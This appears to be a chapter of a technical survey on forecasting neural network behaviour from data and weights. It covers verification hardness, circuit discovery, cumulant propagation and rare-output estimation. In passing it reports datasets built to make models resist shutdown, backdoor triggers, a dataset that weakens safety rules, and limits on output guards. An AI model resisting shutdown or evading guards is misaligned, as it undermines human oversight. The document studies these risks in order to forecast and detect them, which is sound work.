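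Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the strength. They averaged the original model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of this average to its activations on test questions, and recorded its answers. For one model, Qwen3-14B, these are the percentages of answers that named the preferred item:

| Preference in the data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
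|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close, the third is far too low, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples and reported the best result. The forecast for pandas took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning.

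### Tracing a concept back to the data

For influence functions, described in the previous section, the measurement φ is usually the loss on one test answer, so they can pick out examples that share the answer's wording instead of the trait. *Concept Influence* replaces this loss with the strength of an internal concept on a test prompt:

φ(w) = v·a(x_test; w).

The rest of the calculation stays the same.

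For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples this method ranked highest worked better on all four datasets than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a malice score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on a highly ranked subset gave a score about ten times as high, so the effect was concentrated in those examples.

*Concept Influence* needs much more computation than the simpler scores to reach this accuracy. For 1,000 examples, it took 1,170 seconds, not counting the inverse Hessian, compared with 142 for the persona-vector score and 57 for the version without y′. The simplest version also did best on a real collection of conversations. With 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset's score of 67 for following instructions and reduced the harm score from 2.3 to 0.8.

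Only the two simpler scores can give a warning before training. In these experiments, *Concept Influence* used the fine-tuned model's test answers, so it explained a change that had already happened.

### Forecasting effects that nobody has named

A persona vector measures only the trait someone chose. A developer who screened the bird names for malice would probably have found nothing, and few people would think to test for a 19th-century character.

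*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) starts from the data instead of a trait. Its method applies statistical tests to preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, to find the sparse-autoencoder features that differ most between the better and worse answers. People can then review these features for anything they don't want the model to learn. The method helped to reveal that Dolci, a widely used dataset, makes models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules. It can still miss anything that the autoencoder doesn't represent as a feature or that a reviewer doesn't recognise as a problem.

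*Concept Influence* includes a related test on a tiny language model with a hidden trigger. Comparing the model's features before and after training identified the examples that had taught it the trigger, without needing a description of the trigger. This again requires training the model first.

Another approach is to ask a language model to read the data and guess how training on it will change behaviour. To test this, Ye and colleagues built a program to search for ordinary-seeming datasets with unexpected effects. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers, each of which induced one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset of everyday questions and answers led a model to apologise repeatedly when criticised.

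Claude Opus 4.8 read examples from each dataset and listed four possible side effects, without knowing the eight behaviours. At least one of its guesses matched the intended effect for 81% of the datasets. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't penalise false alarms, and a developer would have to investigate every guess.

Ye and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to choose from the eight behaviours. An answer was correct if the dataset induced the chosen behaviour. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were correct 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was correct 86% of the time on the same datasets. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time because most datasets induced several behaviours. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and guessing 12.5%.

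The side effects often carried over to other models. The program had selected the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. This suggests that many of the effects, unlike those of insecure code, depend mainly on the data and so might be predictable from it. But the figure was only 53% for datasets whose effect all three language models had failed to identify in a multiple-choice test. Some effects also disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the same model on the same data again, so even a perfect reader of the data could sometimes be wrong.

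## What has been proved about the difficulty of prediction from weights?

A network's weights fix every output, so someone who has them doesn't need to guess what training did. But many important questions are about more than one output, such as whether a model will ever do a certain thing, or which of its components are responsible when it does. Theorists have proved that several of these questions are hard to answer in general, whatever the method.

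### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network's weights, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The task is to find out whether any input in the region gives an output without that property. Take the distance network from the first section, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. We might ask whether y ever exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Testing a million random inputs would find no such case, but it wouldn't prove that none exists.

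We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by checking each possible combination of hidden unit states. A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off if it outputs 0. The two units can't both be on, because their sums have opposite signs. If both are off, y = 0. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ − x₂, and if only h₂ is on, y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1.

Within each on-off pattern of the ReLU units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so linear programming, a fast standard method, can answer the question. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a network with no non-linear units needs only one linear program. But n ReLU units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

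### Why verification is NP-complete

There might be a better method than going through every pattern, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which suggests that no method is fast on all of them. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Here a solution is an input that breaks the property, and one run of the network checks it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

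The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. The player gets a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and has to choose true or false for each letter so that all the conditions hold. For each condition, the network computes

v = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where each q is 1 if that part of the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If all three parts are false, v = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and v = 1. The network then adds up the v's. With m conditions, the total reaches m only if they all hold, so anyone who can tell whether the output ever reaches m can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

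The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the units they added to exclude intermediate values don't exclude 0.5. (Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 would exclude all intermediate values.) They also didn't show that a bad input can always be short enough to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) discusses this second gap but says there is no reason to doubt the result. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

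NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, provided that P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, differs from NP. Most theorists believe that it does, but the question was still open in December 2026. Even if they are right, the theorem is about how the time needed for the hardest networks grows with their size, and it doesn't give the time needed for any particular network.

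It is easier to check that a network breaks the property than that it satisfies it. A single bad input shows a violation, and running the network once on that input confirms it. A proof that no bad input exists may have to cover an enormous number of on-off patterns among the network's units.

### Verifying a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which couldn't rule out faults in untested cases.

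Reluplex considers the on and off cases of a unit separately only when it can't otherwise make progress, rather than starting by listing patterns of on and off units. Each split narrows the range of values other units can take. If a unit's sum can then only be positive, the unit must be on. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

The solver Reluplex was used to check the score for "clear of conflict", the advice the system should favour when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved that the score stays within a set limit for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. In a test of another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice differed from that of the lookup table the network was meant to replace. The proofs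 are not completely certain, because the solver rounds numbers.

### Counting and explaining

Some questions are probably harder than verification. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. It shows that finding the smallest set of input values that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are, is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is larger than NP.

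Counting the inputs that give the output 1 is #P-complete, which theorists believe to be harder still. Counting is #P-complete even for a perceptron, a network with no hidden units. Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the network's average output, so computing that average exactly is also hard. Estimating it is much easier, because running the network on 10,000 random inputs would usually give the average to within one percentage point.

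*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proved that the choice of input distribution can greatly affect how hard a model is to explain, including when developers pair the model with a detector for unfamiliar inputs so that only realistic ones are considered.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that the range of inputs can also change the answer. Its example is a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 test inputs, but 15 are needed over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Simas could prove this without trying them all because the classifier is a decision tree. For functions described by a circuit of logic gates, even checking whether one of the circuit's inputs is unnecessary is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an NP-complete puzzle has no solution.

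### Finding circuits

Finding a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, can also be hard. On the input (3, 1), the distance network gives the right output with h₁ alone, so h₁ is a sufficient circuit for that input. But a circuit that works for every input needs both hidden units.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many kinds of circuit search are in multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of transformers. In the table, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

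| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most k neurons from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
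| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples but not to another? | Fast | Unknown |

The hard questions in the table stay hard even when the network has few layers and k is small. For example, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 10,000, and under standard assumptions no method avoids this kind of growth in every case. The question about surviving removal becomes manageable if the chosen group is small, since a group of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to test.

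The first three questions don't get easier if we accept a set of neurons that is only close to the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, or within any chosen percentage of its size. They also ruled out several kinds of method that may use randomness or occasionally fail. These results are about the circuit's size, and they leave for later work whether it would be easier to find a circuit that only roughly matches the network's output.

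Removing neurons one at a time can miss the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example, simplified here, in which a network's output is the sum of three components, x₂, x₁ and −x₁. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three. But removing x₁ and −x₁ together leaves the output unchanged, so the smallest circuit is x₂ alone.

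A circuit with at least one essential neuron is much easier to find. If neurons are removed one by one, in any order, some single removal must break the circuit, because the full network reproduces the output and an empty one normally doesn't. A search that repeatedly halves the range can find such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, which may still include many neurons that do nothing.

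Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods find circuits of this weaker kind, which would help explain why some circuits match the network on a test set but fail elsewhere. They add that the NP-completeness results let researchers translate the questions about given inputs into logic problems like 3-SAT, for which good solvers exist.

### Rice's theorem

A computer can always solve an NP-complete problem eventually, but some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. By Rice's theorem, the question of whether a program has a given property is undecidable if the property concerns what the program does, as opposed to how it is written, and some programs have it while others lack it.

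Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). It follows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will delete a particular file. Given any program M, we can write another that runs M and then, if M stops, deletes the file. An algorithm that could always predict the deletion could therefore also tell whether M stops.

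In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while keeping a memory. They considered networks that have unlimited memory, use exact fractions of any length, or may run forever. They proved that no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether small changes to the input lead to only small changes in the output. They note that tests may still exist for restricted classes of network.

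The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network whose inputs have limited length and precision, because a finite table could list its output for every input. The drone networks replaced a real table of this kind that took up more than two gigabytes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all prompts of 1,000 tokens would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. Any property of those outputs is therefore decidable in principle, but the table doesn't help in practice because filling it in would mean running the model on every prompt.

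Rice's theorem matters more for agents that write programs and run them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard, a filter that reads each output and blocks or passes it. If a model can produce any text, an error-free guard exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this when the forbidden texts are exactly the programs that would ever take a harmful action. So even someone who could predict every word an agent writes might be unable to predict what its programs will do.

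If the harmful actions are on a list, a monitor that sees every action can still stop a program just before it takes one. Whether a program will take a harmful action within a set time is also decidable, because one can run the program for that long and see. Amer and colleagues add that their theorem sets no minimum on a guard's average error, so a guard could be right almost all the time.

### Computational irreducibility

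Computational irreducibility may also limit prediction. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between. In his 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park argues that advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems often are. The most efficient way to predict such a system in detail would then be to run it in the same environment. Simplified models could still give reliable forecasts, but only of limited kinds, just as an ecologist may predict a forest's mix of species but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

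For some tasks, mathematics supports this view. Some problems can be solved by a program in n³ steps but not by any program in n² steps. As an earlier section explained, a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle solve any problem in P, including these. If a transformer solves one of these problems, no method can predict all of its answers in n² steps.

However, nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible in general, and Park's argument rests mainly on an analogy with biology. Even if single runs have no shortcut, shortcuts could still exist for questions about many runs. In the first section's example of a catastrophe with three independent conditions, knowing the structure greatly reduced the number of runs needed, although each run still took as much computation.

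Readers of the essay made related objections. One pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another argued that the essay's reasoning would also make people unpredictable, since they are at least as complicated, yet we predict a good deal about them from their goals and habits. A third objected that predictability is a matter of degree, with ecology near one end and chemistry near the other.

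Park agreed that such coarse predictions are possible but doubted that predictions based on a model's internals would hold in unfamiliar environments. The worry is reasonable because the weights don't describe the environment. But we need experiments to find out whether internals can reveal something like an intention to deceive, because we can't infer that from irreducibility alone.

### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

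The hardness proofs use networks designed to encode a puzzle. Trained networks might be much easier to analyse, as the drone networks were. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible for circuits but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Under cryptographic assumptions, though, some hidden behaviours can't be found efficiently from a network's weights.

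A forecaster may also not need a guarantee. Verification has to account for every input in a region, but an estimate of an average can be close even if it is wrong about many inputs. The next section covers mechanistic estimates, which take advantage of this.

Researchers can now get guarantees about how closely a circuit in a small network matches the full network. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any input within a small distance of some chosen images. They start with the whole network and remove a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

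They compared this with the usual approach, which checks the circuit only on sample inputs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Circuit sizes are average numbers of neurons for MNIST and of image filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region (%) | Size of sampled circuits | Size of proved circuits | Average time to find a proved circuit (minutes) |
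|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| MNIST | 19.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 |
| GTSRB | 27.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most failed on some inputs close to the images on which they had seemed to work. The guarantees don't cover inputs far from the chosen images, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

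## Can a network's average and rare outputs be calculated without running it?

Researchers have two main ways to work out a network's average behaviour from its weights. Some prove that an average, such as accuracy over all possible inputs, is at least a certain value. Others calculate an estimate that is usually close but isn't guaranteed to be close for any particular network.

### Shorter proofs from explanations

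In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. They trained a tiny transformer with one attention layer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Across 151 random seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input list would multiply the work by more than 64.

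Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Attention takes a weighted average over the list, which allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must get a list like (5, 9, 30, 12) right if it gets certain simpler lists right, such as (5, 5, 30, 12) and (9, 9, 30, 12). The simpler lists use only numbers from the original, keep the same largest and last number, and contain at most three different values, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

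Even shorter proofs cover only two numbers at a time and use the worst case for the third. The table gives the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) each proof requires and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
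| Consider two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking the simpler lists takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses fewer than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation is only sixteenfold and loses another 25 points.

Among some proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. The tightness of the guarantee therefore also partly measures how faithful the explanation is.

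### Small errors that add up

A proof has to allow for the worst case in every part of the network it leaves unexplained, which becomes a serious problem when there are many such parts.

In the transformer, the attention between two numbers depends on a product of several matrices. The product follows one simple pattern almost exactly, with a main component about 600 times as large as the next. Multiplying the matrices takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one separately, which introduced a small error each time. Their bound on the total error assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way. It was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

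The worst-case total error can be much larger than the typical one. For example, if 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum could be as large as 10,000, but its typical size is about 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates that hold in typical cases.

### Passing averages through a network

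Such an estimate can come from passing a description of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. Take two inputs, a and b, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Let

h₁ = ReLU(3a + 4b), h₂ = ReLU(4a + 3b), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

We want the average of y.

Both weighted sums are normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so their standard deviation is 5. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean σ/√(2π). So h₁ and h₂ each have mean 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Each has variance 25/2 − 25/(2π), or about 8.52.

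The average of h₁ − h₂ is therefore 0. But the average of y is above 0, because the last ReLU keeps the positive differences and sets the negative ones to 0. How far above 0 it is depends on how widely the difference varies.

Mean propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The variance of their difference is then 8.52 + 8.52 = 17.04. If we also treat the difference as normal, the average of y is √17.04/√(2π) ≈ 1.65.

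This estimate is much too high, because h₁ and h₂ usually rise and fall together. Covariance propagation includes their covariance, which is about 8.05, so the variance of their difference is 2 × (8.52 − 8.05) ≈ 0.94, and the estimate falls to 0.39.

The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. The remaining error comes from treating the difference as normally distributed. Both hidden units are off about 45% of the time, so the difference is exactly 0 far more often than it would be under a normal distribution. Correcting for this with a statistic called the fourth cumulant brings the estimate to about 0.34.

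### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are.

Cumulant propagation tracks these numbers up to some order K:

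1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each set of weights W, update the cumulants exactly. Means μ become Wμ, covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, and a table of order k needs k copies of W.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the new cumulants from the old ones, using the first few terms of a series.
4. At the output, report the first cumulant, which is the estimated mean.

Wu and colleagues use only the first term of the series for the covariance between two different units. In a random network with n units per layer, the correlation between different units is typically about 1/√n, so the omitted terms are tiny when n is large. The method would work badly in the example above, because the two weighted sums there have a correlation of 0.96. It would give a covariance of 24 × ½ × ½ = 6 instead of 8.05, and an estimate of 0.90 instead of 0.39.

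A unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink in this way, so Wu and colleagues handle variances and similar terms separately. When they removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights and n units per layer, their best method reaches a typical error of ε in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs of the network and each run takes about n² operations.

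Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Sampling would need nᴷ runs to match this, or about nᴷ⁺² operations. The basic cumulant method takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations, and a version that stores the largest table in compressed form takes about nᴷ when K is at least 3. If the target error falls between two orders, K has to be rounded up, so the compressed version is guaranteed to need fewer operations than sampling only by a factor of n.

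The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows. The faster running time requires a target squared error of order 1/n² or less. The theorem assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it.

Their experiments did use ReLU. They estimated the true means by running each network about 17 billion times, then compared the methods at equal numbers of operations. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions had squared errors around 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's, and they beat sampling across operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold.

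To study rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was above 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing. Their method, cumulant propagation, used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

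### Where the calculation breaks down

Cumulant propagation works less well in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their tests roughly agree. Sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers it was already better than fourth-order cumulant propagation. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or for narrow networks at very small errors.

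The savings are also counted in operations, which don't translate directly into running time. On real hardware, the methods beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost to it in deeper ones. A small share of the operations took up most of the time because they ran inefficiently in Python, which better code might fix.

The most serious limitation is that the method relies on random weights. Training can make a few particular high-order cumulants large, and a method that drops everything above order K would miss them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

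In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each training step. ARC suggests keeping "advice" that shows which high-order cumulants have become important, but it hasn't yet made this work.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture is that calculation from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation of that structure. *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. For every architecture M, it proposes an estimator G. For every choice of weights θ, there should be an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, that lets G meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

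- G takes no more time than a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts c, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve the same.
- G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The context c is part of the input, and G has to estimate the average output over the rest of the input. Without c, the explanation could just state this average, but it has no room to list the averages for every possible context.

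The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose that a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, and that 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, keeping the average of 0 for the untested inputs, because the analysis has found no structural reason to expect them to give 1 as well. It would estimate 1 only with an explanation of why the output is always 1.

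ARC illustrates why such explanations should exist with a logic circuit whose output averages 0.49 when a simple analysis predicts 0.50. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. For example, several gates might share inputs, and the explanation could include this fact. Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten input bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation would then need to identify only those ten bits, because the estimator could check the combinations itself.

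People don't have to understand these explanations, because an algorithm would read them and return a number, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, which is all a forecaster needs. In Gross and colleagues' work, people found the rule and built proofs around it, but ARC expects large trained networks to contain structures too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Its explanations would be in a formal language and could be as long as the network's list of weights.

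An explanation might exist but be impossible to find, so ARC also proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, in a comparable amount of time. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation. In this version, the accuracy guarantee would come from how the explanation was built.

The principle remains unproved. So far, ARC has methods that match sampling for random networks and a few other random problems, and it has made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer and trained output weights. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

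### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, launched a public contest to improve on ARC's methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

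AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half. Lower scores are better. Stopping plain sampling early therefore brings little benefit, since half as many runs would double the error and halve the multiplier.

| Stage | Units per layer | Layers | FLOP budget per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
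| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In both main phases, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

In Phase 1, sampling did better than ARC had hoped. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026, and winners were to be announced on 15 November, according to a contestant's post.

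The public scores from Phase 1 are provisional, because the organisers were still re-running entries on new networks when Phase 2 opened. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, gives the best public score as 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than the 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. The winning method is unpublished, so it isn't clear how much it relied on the weights. Two entries with much lower scores disappeared from the leaderboard when the organisers recalculated it.

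Some published entries only improved the sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread ones, the same for every network, and used a faster method of matrix multiplication. Its score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ was 4.2 times better than that of plain sampling.

Others also used information from inside the network. They ran a small trial batch to find units that rarely switched on, then left those units out of the main calculation. Team Puffi also calculated the expected average activations at the ninth layer and used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct the final result. According to jamesrahenry, this correction reduced the error by 17.6%, and the entry scored 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

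Team Puffi's separate entry that used no sampling scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. But on a test set of 30 networks, its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of third-order cumulant propagation, an earlier calculation method.

These examples may not represent the leading entries. An earlier post, also titled *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, almost all of them undocumented.

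The contest also doesn't refute the theory for wide networks, because 32 layers is very deep for a width of 256. In a separate comparison, jamesrahenry tested a simple calculation against sampling with equal compute. The two were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 size. The depth at which sampling became more accurate rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. However, this comparison allowed sampling only about 500 runs at width 256. Sampling is much more accurate with the contest's 65,000 runs, while a simple calculation can't use the extra compute.

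### Rare outputs of language models

For trained language models, no comparable calculation exists, and the methods for estimating rare outputs still begin by running the model. They use its internals to extract more information from each run. Wu and Hilton posed the problem in 2024 by asking how likely a small transformer is to give a chosen token its highest score when the input is a random sequence of tokens. The probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

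Researchers have tried two ways to estimate how often a network outputs a chosen rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations from ordinary runs and splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, so a thousand runs yield a million artificial activations. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is often untrue.

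Importance sampling often produced no suitable input, which made its estimate exactly zero. The Itakura–Saito loss used to score the estimates, described in the first section, is infinite in that case. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have outside a benchmark.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

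∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) dt,

where s is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If s is 0, then α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalises both kinds of error equally.

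To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by p^(α−2). With α = 1.5, the scaled loss is about 3 for an estimate ten times too high or too low. With the value of s they used, it is about 30 for an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event.

They also introduce a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one tenth. The method works on activations near the model's output and rates each one by how close the chosen token is to having the highest score. It discards the lowest-rated activations, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies in line with a fitted model of what activations normally look like. It repeats this until the chosen token has the highest score. The estimated probability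 is the product of the fractions of activations kept at each step.

Which method did best depended on the loss function. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because its estimates tend to be too high. Overestimating may be safer when checking for catastrophic failures, but it would also cause more false alarms.

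The probabilities this benchmark treats as true are estimates from about four billion runs. A one-in-a-billion event would appear only about four times, giving a relative standard error of about 48%. The estimators' errors were much larger.

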